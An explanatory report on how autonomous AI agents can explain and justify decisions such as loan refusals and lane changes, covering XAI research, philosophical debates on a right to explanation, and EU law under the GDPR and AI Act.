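# How autonomous AI agents can explain and justify their decisions to people

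## Autonomous agents and the people who ask them for reasons

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues goals over time by choosing actions based on what it observes, without a person approving each step. These agents drive taxis, handle loan applications and do office work on computers, and the people affected by their decisions often want reasons. They may want an explanation (what led the agent to its decision) or a justification (why the decision was right or permissible). Research on explainable AI (XAI) develops ways to provide both. The field developed around programs that make one prediction at a time, and its older methods are poorly suited to agents.

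### Agents, policies and systems of agents

Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. In 1997, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser narrowed this to systems that act over time in pursuit of their own agenda. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's autonomy, its power to change its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can take on. One of their worked examples is a Waymo self-driving car.

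A self-driving car and a bank's lending agent both fit this definition. The car, taking a passenger to the airport, detects a slow lorry ahead with its cameras and radar and moves into the left lane. The lending agent receives an application, fetches the applicant's credit file, asks for two missing payslips, reads them and refuses the loan. A credit-scoring program that turns a completed form into a number may lead to the same refusal, but it is not an agent in this sense because it takes no steps towards a goal.

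An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand ("change lanes if the gap exceeds 40 metres"), or the agent can learn one. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard notation. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state of the world, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each available action, π(a|s). The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

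If the car always takes the action with the highest value, it changed lanes because Q(s, change) was larger than Q(s, keep). That explanation is true but useless to the passenger, because each value combines every later reward on the way to the airport and the passenger wants to know which part mattered.

In recent years developers have built many agents around large language models, which are programs that generate text. The model receives a goal in ordinary language, writes out intermediate reasoning (its chain of thought), calls a tool such as a database or a web browser, and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it produces a final answer or action. The agent's policy is the trained model together with its instructions, memory and tools. The lending agent is easiest to picture as an agent of this kind.

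In a multi-agent system, the agents' choices affect one another, so an outcome may depend on more than one of them. Two self-driving cars heading for the same gap form such a system, as do three agents at a bank when one checks documents, another estimates risk and the third decides. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that such interactions can produce outcomes the programmers did not foresee.

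### Why an agent is harder to explain than a prediction

A credit-scoring program computes a score y = f(x) from a form x, and explaining the score means saying which parts of x made y what it is. An agent produces a trajectory, which Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write as a sequence (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …) of internal states, actions and observations. The decision someone asks about may come at the end of that sequence, while its cause is near the beginning. If a lending agent misread a monthly salary as an annual one on the first payslip it opened, it could wrongly refuse the loan even if it made no mistakes afterward. An explanation of the last step alone would give low income as the reason and miss the error.

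Plans also change on the way. The car may have planned to stay behind the lorry until the exit, then dropped that plan when the lorry braked. A question about the lane change is then partly about the abandoned plan. Other agents make the explanation harder still, because the car's choice depended on what the driver behind seemed likely to do, and that driver was reacting to the car.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested how well older methods that score the influence of each input work on agents. The methods gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task. With language-model agents doing airline customer service and web research, they could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show which rule the agent had broken in a particular failed run. Checking each run's record against a list of possible faults worked better. Agents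 losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Another language model did the checking without knowing how the runs had ended, but the link between fault and failure is a correlation. The test also concerned diagnosis by engineers, whose needs differ from those of a refused applicant. The results still support the basic point that input scores leave out the order of events.

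### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) named the problem "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They define it as requiring three things of an agent that pursues complex objectives over an extended period: it must record the decisions it makes while planning, acting and monitoring, produce summary reports of its activity in terms people can follow, and answer questions about specific choices and the reasons for them. Their example is a military robot that carries out a mission and then attends a debriefing. They judge this kind of explanation much harder than explaining choices one at a time, as a film recommender might.

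They go on to list what such an agent has to be able to do:

- explain its planning, including the alternatives it considered, why it preferred one, and what it expected from each;
- report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as required, and how they relate to its goals and plans;
- explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted;
- put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

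A full answer for the lane change would be roughly that the car's goal was to reach the airport by nine, it estimated that staying behind the lorry would add four minutes to the trip, it considered whether to slow down or overtake, and it overtook once the gap on the left was long enough. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four demands.

Their account assumes an agent that plans by searching through alternatives, but many agents don't plan this way. Sado and colleagues distinguish deliberative agents, which keep a model of the world and use it to plan, from reactive agents, which respond directly to each situation. Reinforcement learning often produces reactive agents. A car controlled by such an agent has no plan or rejected options to report, and at best has a value for each action. Any explanation it gives in terms of beliefs and goals must come from something other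 than its own planning, and whether that explanation is accurate is a separate question.

Explainable agency is also distinct from interpretable machine learning, though the two share much of their vocabulary. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, distinguish data-driven from goal-driven explanation. A data-driven explanation describes how the input to a trained model led to its output, for instance which entries in a credit file lowered the score. A goal-driven explanation gives what an agent was trying to do and why it took that course. A self-driving car may need both if a neural network classifies the object ahead as a lorry and a separate planner decides to pass it.

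Anjomshoae and colleagues add that silence is risky because people attribute beliefs and intentions to machines much as they do to each other. A passenger who gets no explanation will make one up, and may get it wrong. They reviewed 62 studies of explainable agency from the decade to 2018 and found that a considerable share were conceptual, lacked an evaluation or dealt with fairly simple scenarios.

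Agents now on the market differ in how much of a record they give users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used general-purpose agents as it stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave users a detailed trace of actions with the chain of thought visible. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed trace of tool use. The survey involved no testing, and developers may keep logs that users never see.

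Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that even complete records of an agent's actions are often too long for a non-technical reader, and that existing tools for analysing them mostly help developers with debugging. Their method turns a trace into a step-by-step report and a short narrative. For each requirement of the task, it compares whether the agent treated the matter as settled with whether the trace contains any evidence that it was. It would show a mismatch if a lending agent refused an applicant for low income without opening a payslip.

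### Who asks

These accounts have a wider audience than the person sitting in the car. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, distinguishes five groups in its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, published in final form as IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022). In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind the draft standard, which grades transparency separately for each group.

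End users want a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they can begin to predict it. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a person asking a care robot what it would do if that person fell down. Bystanders and the wider public need more basic information, first that they are dealing with a machine and then whether it is recording them. Safety certifiers look for evidence of how the maker tested the system, which at higher levels may include source code and the origin of training data. Accident investigators need a record, modeled on an aircraft's flight recorder, of the events before a crash and, ideally, the system's internal decisions. Lawyers and expert witnesses have to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also ask how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

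The scheme fits the car well. The passenger is the user, the driver behind is a bystander, and a collision would involve the other groups. It fits the loan less well, even though the draft explicitly covers loan recommendation systems. The user of a lending agent is usually the bank's loan officer, and the applicant, who has the most at stake, is neither a user nor quite a bystander. Applicants typically want to know whether the bank treated them fairly and what they could do to get a different answer. The operator (the bank or the company that runs the cars) also falls outside the five groups, because the draft treats operators as people who apply the standard. But operators also need reasons, at least to know when to step in or take an agent out of service.

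One person can fit several of the categories in a list like this. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Nearly all had worked in more than one role, and their responsibilities kept shifting. A developer might also train users, and a user might write some software. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way, and many had to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got. The study is good evidence against designing one fixed explanation per job title. It is weak evidence about what the public wants, because all 18 were mid-career or senior professionals with postgraduate degrees, and the study was not designed to reach people like the loan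 applicant or the passenger.

### What they ask

If roles are unstable, the question a person asks is a better guide to the answer they need. That is the position of *Questioning the AI* (2020), for which Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM and compiled a bank of questions that users put to AI systems. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, extend the list to agents. The main kinds look like this in the two cases:

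| Kind of question | Refused loan | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Did the agent read my second payslip? | Did the car signal first? |
| Why? | Why did it refuse? | Why did the car change lanes? |
| Why not? | Why didn't it ask for more documents? | Why didn't the car slow down? |
| Why this and not that? | Why a refusal and not a smaller loan? | Why the left lane and not the right? |
| What if? | What if I had applied with my partner? | What if the lorry had been faster? |
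| How to get another result? | What would I need to change to get the loan? | What would have kept the car in its lane? |

Winikoff and colleagues also include the reverse of the last question, which is how much could change without changing the result. An agent that plans may also be able to answer questions about the future, such as what it will do next and for what purpose.

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened instead of another, and many plain "why" questions are implicitly contrastive. An applicant who asks why the agent refused a loan usually means "why did it refuse when I expected it to approve?" The contrast determines which facts are relevant. A short credit history might explain why the bank offered no loan at all, while a low salary might explain why it would not lend the full amount.

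A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as this refusal, while a global explanation describes how the system behaves overall, including what the lending agent takes into account, how often it errs, and for which applicants it works poorly. Explanations of agents can also fall between the two. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. A passenger who asks about "all that weaving about" is asking about a sequence.

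In practice the two kinds of explanation support each other. The professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed spoke more often about how a system works in general than about particular decisions, although most XAI tools explain particular decisions. They also kept asking for individual examples near the limits of what a system can handle, and learned about its general behaviour from these edge cases.

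Two forms of local explanation dominate the literature on refused loans. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it moved the output, so the applicant might learn that existing debts counted heavily against them and a steady job slightly in their favour. A counterfactual explanation describes how changing some fact would have changed the decision, for example that the agent would have approved the loan if the applicant had €4,000 less debt. The attribution explains why the agent refused the loan, but the counterfactual comes closer to what an applicant can act on. Both forms were developed for single predictions. If they were applied only to the lending agent's final step, neither would reveal that the agent had misread a payslip several steps earlier.

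## Explaining a decision, justifying it, and giving grounds to contest it

If an AI agent refuses someone a loan and they learn that they would have got it with €4,000 less debt, they know what to change before applying again. They still don't know whether the bank had the right to refuse them or whether the agent had the right figures. Writers on AI often call all three kinds of information an "explanation", although a bank can give any one of them without the others.

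### Four things a bank can give an applicant

If a bank's AI agent refuses a loan, the bank can explain what led the agent to refuse, or it can justify the refusal under a norm, such as a law or its own lending rules. Recourse is information about what the applicant could change to get a different decision in future. Contestability means the applicant has enough information to demand that the bank revoke the decision it has already made.

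Each row below is a separate version of the refused loan in which the applicant gets only one of the four.

| What the bank tells the applicant | What this provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent refused because you defaulted on a loan eight years ago." This is true. | Explanation | Whether the bank's rules allow it to count so old a default. The applicant can't undo the default, and nothing points to an error. |
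| "We never lend to anyone who has defaulted, and you have." This is true, but the agent ignored the default and refused because it misread a payslip. | Justification | What drove the decision. The applicant has no way to discover the misreading, and can't undo the default. |
| "Apply with a guarantor and we will approve the loan." | Recourse | Why the agent refused, whether it was right to, and whether it made a mistake. |
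| "Here is the record the agent used." It lists a monthly salary as an annual one. | Contestability | Whether salary affected the decision, what the rules required, and whether a corrected application would succeed. |

The justification in the table is sound, but it played no part in the agent's decision. A bank that answered every complaint this way could defend any refusal that a rule happened to support, and might never find out that its agent misreads payslips.

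### The drive to the hospital

Langley and colleagues coined the term "explainable agency" in 2017. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) discussed how explaining an act relates to defending it. In his example, a man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards he says that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so arriving quickly mattered more than obeying traffic law.

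Suppose a driver speeds and drives on the pavement because he believes his passenger, a friend, is dying. That belief and his wish to save his friend explain what he did. Ranking a life above traffic rules might justify it. If the friend had only had indigestion and the driver had panicked, the explanation would be the same but the justification much weaker. If the driver had been speeding for fun, unaware that his friend was dying, the ranking would still favour a fast trip but would not explain why he drove that way. Someone could also accept the ranking as a defence of the speeding but not of driving on the pavement, which put pedestrians' lives at risk.

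Langley adds two abilities to explainable agency. A system has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. He proposes that any system with explainable and normative agency will have justified agency without needing another mechanism. A planning agent already compares courses of action by how well they serve its goals. If programmers encode norms as additional goals, each with a value, the agent's record of why it preferred one plan will include the norms it weighed. A self-driving car could then report that it crossed a solid line because avoiding a cyclist had a higher value than staying in lane.

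Langley suggests testing this hypothesis in a simulated city by building the two abilities separately, merging them, and checking whether the combined system gives acceptable answers. He allows that norms may differ from goals in ways that require separate mechanisms.

Even if the hypothesis holds, justified agency does not guarantee that an agent's decisions are justified. The agent would truthfully report the ranking it used, but a court could still find the ranking wrong. Langley also rules out plausible stories made up after the event, and so requires agents whose decisions are transparent to begin with. This requirement excludes opaque policies learned from large training sets, including most agents built on language models.

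### Górski's argument for justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, is less concerned with how the agent reached its result. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, which for a judge may include hunches and moods. The context of justification is the set of reasons that support the conclusion, such as statutes and evidence. Technical explanations of AI belong to discovery, and Górski argues from credit scoring that consumers need justification as well:

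1. Explanation, as XAI researchers use the word, is a technical notion that arose from the needs of developers.
2. Consumers dealing with a business need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
3. The raw output of XAI methods, or a bare notice that the company used AI, does not give them that knowledge.

Górski concludes that a legal right to explanation has to include a legal justification. Otherwise it is a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but consumers gain nothing. The justification would state the facts of the case and the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and connect them by argument. Judges don't have to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but they do have to give reasons for it, and they can't just say that an expert witness decided. He thinks a bank that buys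 a credit score from another company should likewise have to give reasons.

The second premise is hard to dispute, but the other two are too broad. Górski supports the third with studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of software highlighting the passages that most affected its classification of a text. Loan applicants would probably find a list of numerical weights no easier to interpret. But XAI methods also produce counterfactuals, and "you would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt" is knowledge an applicant can use. Górski himself mentions advice to cancel some credit cards as an example of recourse. Counterfactuals are also an exception to the first premise, since their inventors meant them for the people affected by the decisions.

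The difficulty in the second row of the table is more serious. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Such a letter could cite the right provisions even if the agent refused the application because it misread a payslip. The letter would protect the applicant only if it stated the facts the agent had relied on, so that the applicant could dispute them.

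### Justifying a decision and justifying a model

Philosophers also disagree about what a justification should justify. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" to mean a defence of using a model at all, across everyone it might decide about. This defence has an epistemic part, which shows that the model is reliable, and a moral part, which covers matters such as fairness, privacy and whether the institution has legitimate authority. Experts have to produce the defence by testing and auditing the model, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so.

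Huang and Grote report an opposing view from Dishaw (2025), who holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. The definition used here, which concerns whether a decision was permissible under a norm, is closer to Dishaw's. The two senses can lead to different conclusions about the same loan. A bank may be justified in using a lending agent because it has excellent evidence that the agent is accurate and treats all groups alike, even though its refusal of one applicant over a misread payslip is indefensible.

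Huang and Grote distinguish justifying a decision from giving grounds to contest it because the two put the burden of proof on different people. The bank has to show that its model is reliable, whereas an applicant who contests a refusal has to find the error. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review, a correction or a rerun as revoking it. The information could meet a triggering standard, where it is enough to start a review, or an overturn standard, where it is enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard, so an applicant needs to show only a serious possibility of error.

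A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and cooperates with the bank to learn how to succeed next time. But someone contesting a decision suspects that it was wrong, and the bank may prefer that they never find out why.

### Which errors a counterfactual can reveal

Counterfactual explanations take little computation, and most people understand them easily. Huang and Grote ask whether these explanations also help people contest decisions, and go through the ways a decision can be faulty.

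Some counterfactuals can expose discrimination. An applicant who is told "You would have got an interview if you had been white" has enough grounds to demand a review. But many counterfactuals are true of any one decision (the Rashomon problem), and those that show people how to get a better outcome rarely reveal discrimination, because they concern things people can change, such as their debts, rather than race or age, which are the usual grounds for discrimination. A bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that paying off €4,000 of debt would have been enough for approval, without mentioning that being ten years younger would also have been enough. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection.

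A thorough check for discrimination also requires many tests, because characteristics have to be changed together as well as one at a time. A rejected applicant might have succeeded as a white man even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. If each protected characteristic has a single alternative value, n characteristics require 2ⁿ − 1 tests, so two require three tests and ten require 1,023.

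Sometimes even the right counterfactual does not give a person enough grounds to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them after taking personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. But to contest the rejections, he would also have had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it did not affect his ability to do the work.

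A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, which can lead to fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual reveals the mistake only to someone who knows about diet, anaemia and thalassaemia. If the model is right 95% of the time, Yaojun needs that knowledge to argue that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

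Wrong data and computing errors are harder to catch this way. In another of their examples, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. That ratio could be wrong because of a clerical slip, an outdated record or a faulty formula. Suppose she earns €3,000 a month and pays €900 of it towards her debts, a ratio of 30%. The system has taken €3,000 as her annual salary and calculated a ratio of 360%. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below 40%, she can work out her own ratio and see that something is wrong, though not where. If it tells her that she would have qualified with a guarantor, she learns nothing about the error. Since such errors are more or less random, no procedure for choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick one that reveals the error.

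Huang and Grote's better solution is to show Aisha the record and ask her to confirm it. This would catch the misread salary, but it would catch a faulty formula applied to correct figures only if the bank also showed her the ratio it had calculated.

Another kind of fault is training the model to predict the wrong thing. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model on a substitute. They have used health costs as a substitute for health needs, and a school's past results as a substitute for the ability of its current pupils. Huang and Grote treat a bad target variable as a failure of justification and don't include it in their list of grounds for contesting a single decision. A counterfactual can't reveal this fault, because it changes facts about the person but not the target. A patient might learn that higher past costs would have led to more care, but would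 need to know how the developers had defined "need" to see the problem. The experts who validate the model are responsible for finding such faults.

### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the questions. An applicant could query the model several times, changing whichever facts seemed suspicious, instead of receiving one counterfactual from the bank. Behm could have tested whether a higher personality score would have changed the decision, and then whether being of another race would have. The employer could no longer disclose only the harmless answers, and applicants could draw on facts about themselves that only they know.

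Queries have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants therefore need to choose their questions well, but many won't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows every detail of their own life but can't tell which detail matters until a doctor asks. Huang and Grote propose giving applicants summaries of the factors the model relies on most, and help from case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes. A case worker who heard about Behm's diagnosis and his good job reports could have suggested asking about the personality test.

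Case workers cost money, and a bank may object that the queries expose trade secrets. People who understand how a model decides can also game it, and well-off people are best placed to do so. Huang and Grote present their scheme as one possible arrangement and have not tested it on applicants. The scheme also assumes a model that decides directly from a set of facts. A lending agent that gathers its own documents would have to repeat the whole process for each query, and if its policy is stochastic, it could reach different decisions on identical facts.

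### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

The bank would not have to do any of this unless applicants had a right to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people in the European Union now have such a legal right, while the United States has no general one. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) asks whether people have a moral right to explanations regardless of the law. She adopts an account of rights on which a limit on what decision-makers may do amounts to a right if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects that interest better than the alternatives would, and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

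Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities they need when institutions have power over them. These are the abilities to have a say in the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders. Her example of someone without these abilities is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can neither obey the law nor defend himself. Opaque algorithms put loan applicants in a milder version of his position.

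For the second condition, she has to show that people need explanations and that evidence of wrongdoing would not be enough. Behm had some evidence, because a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw its significance and filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer, and unless they know why an employer thinks a test score is relevant, they can't tell that using it is objectionable.

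The third condition creates a dilemma because simple explanations may be too vague to help anyone, while detailed personal ones may burden institutions too much. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a general account of the rules, with the main reasons for them and what people usually have to do to satisfy them. She would also give people free access to experts who can help them use this account. Much of what she calls explanation is therefore what this report calls justification and recourse.

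Her best evidence that general rules can expose individual mistakes is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. It treated people as if they had earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers who had earned nothing in some fortnights received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their own cases without knowing how the system had processed their files. Aisha would benefit in the same way if the bank published its 40% limit, because she would not have to depend on receiving the right counterfactual.

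### Objections to the right

One objection is that the right sets a double standard. Huang and Grote cite Zerilli and colleagues (2019) for the worry that people demand more transparency from algorithms than they ever have from human officials. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also see no good reason to single out automated decisions. This is an objection to rights that cover only machines, but Vredenburgh's covers any institution with the relevant kind of power, and her leading example is a bureaucracy with no computers in it. She adds that algorithms are often easier to explain than officials, so the requirements for them should be at least as strict. She removes the inconsistency by requiring more of human decision-makers too, which makes the burden of providing explanations a more pressing concern.

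Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, thinks a right to explanation would place an enormous burden on institutions. Banks, hospitals and police forces would have to open their decision-making to more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. She also doubts that institutions could give people the explanations they want. It may be impossible to identify which factors made the difference in a complex model. And an applicant who learns that a short loan history counted against them may want to know why it counted. The length of someone's loan history might indicate how responsibly they handle credit, or it might only correlate with wealth. Taylor argues that a machine has no reasons of its own to give, and that a company often keeps its reasons secret. She proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes, for instance by whether they consistently favour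 the wealthy.

Karlan and Kugelberg reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They argue that the most plausible versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way of getting what people want from them. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) had already objected on practical grounds that such a right leaves individuals to challenge bad systems themselves and often comes too late to help them.

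Defenders of the right to explanation have answers to much of this. *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a Cardiff University post, points out that an explanation can leave out almost everything and still be true. A driver can correctly say that the engine stalled because they forgot the clutch, without describing the engine. A simplified account of a model misleads only when the missing details would change what a person should do. Vredenburgh's right applies even though the machine has no reasons, because the right is a claim against the institution, which chose to use the model and can say why it counts loan history. The institution now keeps those reasons secret, which is an argument for the right.

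*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) offers critics a compromise in which opaque systems support decisions that people make and can explain. This may work for a bank whose loan officers use a risk score. The proposal excludes systems that largely replace human decision-making, so it does not apply to an agent that refuses loans by itself.

Huang and Grote reply to Taylor that judging outcomes leaves out the individual's agency. A bank's approval rates could be fair even though its agent misread one applicant's payslip. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right to explanation. Aisha's case partly supports their view, because the simplest way to find the error was to let her check her record. The argument for explanations is stronger when the record is correct but the agent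 misused it, for example by discriminating against a single applicant.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge the foundation of Vredenburgh's argument. Explanations that serve self-advocacy have to be true and open to independent checking. But in some decisions nobody can state the criteria in advance, and the decision-maker has to discover them while deciding. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full explanations in these cases would make the decisions worse, so self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation. Where people are owed such explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust. The objection is weak when a decision rests on a fixed debt limit, and stronger when an agent weighs hundreds of signals to predict who will repay.

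Grote and Paulo (2025), as Huang and Grote summarise them, object that most people lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly. They argue that independent institutions should vouch for the safety of models instead, as they do in medicine. Counterfactuals may not fully avoid this objection. Even children can reason about what would have happened otherwise, but recognising a counterfactual as evidence of a mistake is harder than understanding it, as Yaojun's case shows.

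Vredenburgh replies that people don't have to understand explanations alone. When Indiana automated its welfare applications in a pilot programme, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask what they meant. Previously, they could have called a caseworker, who would have told them which form they had forgotten to sign. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single person could, such as one employer's test repeatedly screening out people with the same illness.

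## What laws and technical standards require an agent to explain

If an AI agent refuses someone's loan application in the European Union, that person can legally demand an explanation, but a passenger generally can't demand to know why a self-driving car changed lanes. The difference is mostly due to what two EU laws cover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions that use personal data and significantly affect people, and the AI Act applies to AI systems used for sensitive purposes that it lists. Technical standards cover both cases and describe in more detail what a good explanation contains, but companies can choose whether to follow them.

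### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

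Neither article mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this in two cases about credit scores.

The first began when a lender refused a German woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. If the score counted only as a step towards the bank's decision,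 SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank generally couldn't, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The second case concerned an Austrian phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator turned a customer down because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

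In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and clear about which of their data the company used. The company must provide it even if the system is complex.

The Court also ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The second point matters most for agents, because it means a bank could not meet its duty by sending a refused applicant the lending agent's complete record of documents opened, tools called and text generated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

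The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must state what really drove the decision. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain the difference between the good rating it reported to the customer and the bad one that led to the refusal. However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list or say how someone outside the company could tell whether an explanation was true to the decision. It pointed instead to a separate right in Article 15 to see one's personal data and check that they are correct. An applicant whose payslip the agent had misread would be more likely to discover the error by using that right than by asking for an explanation.

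Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data in such cases, and the Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

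The judges quoted official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, and a formula alone would fail their test of intelligibility. Lawyers disagree about what the judgment requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concluded that companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas, which is closer to what the Vienna expert wanted than to what the Court decided.

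The ruling does not specify which counterfactual a bank should give when many are true, so a bank could pick the least embarrassing one. It also requires only an explanation, so a bank that accurately describes how it reached a decision does not have to show in the same answer that the decision was right.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR proposals in late July 2026, after the changes to the AI Act had become law.

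### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act divides the work of explaining between two kinds of company. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. A bank that builds its own lending agent is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the Act as it now stands. Three articles matter most here:

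| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and known risks |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | The people who oversee the system for the deployer | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
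| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

A refused applicant can directly invoke only Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, mark students' work, price life and health insurance, decide on public benefits or help to examine asylum claims. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

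*EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, notes that the article applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. The guide describes the two rights as cumulative. But Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one, and the CJEU has since found such a right in the GDPR. Article 86 therefore adds most when a human makes the final decision, such as when a loan officer refuses an application on an agent's advice.

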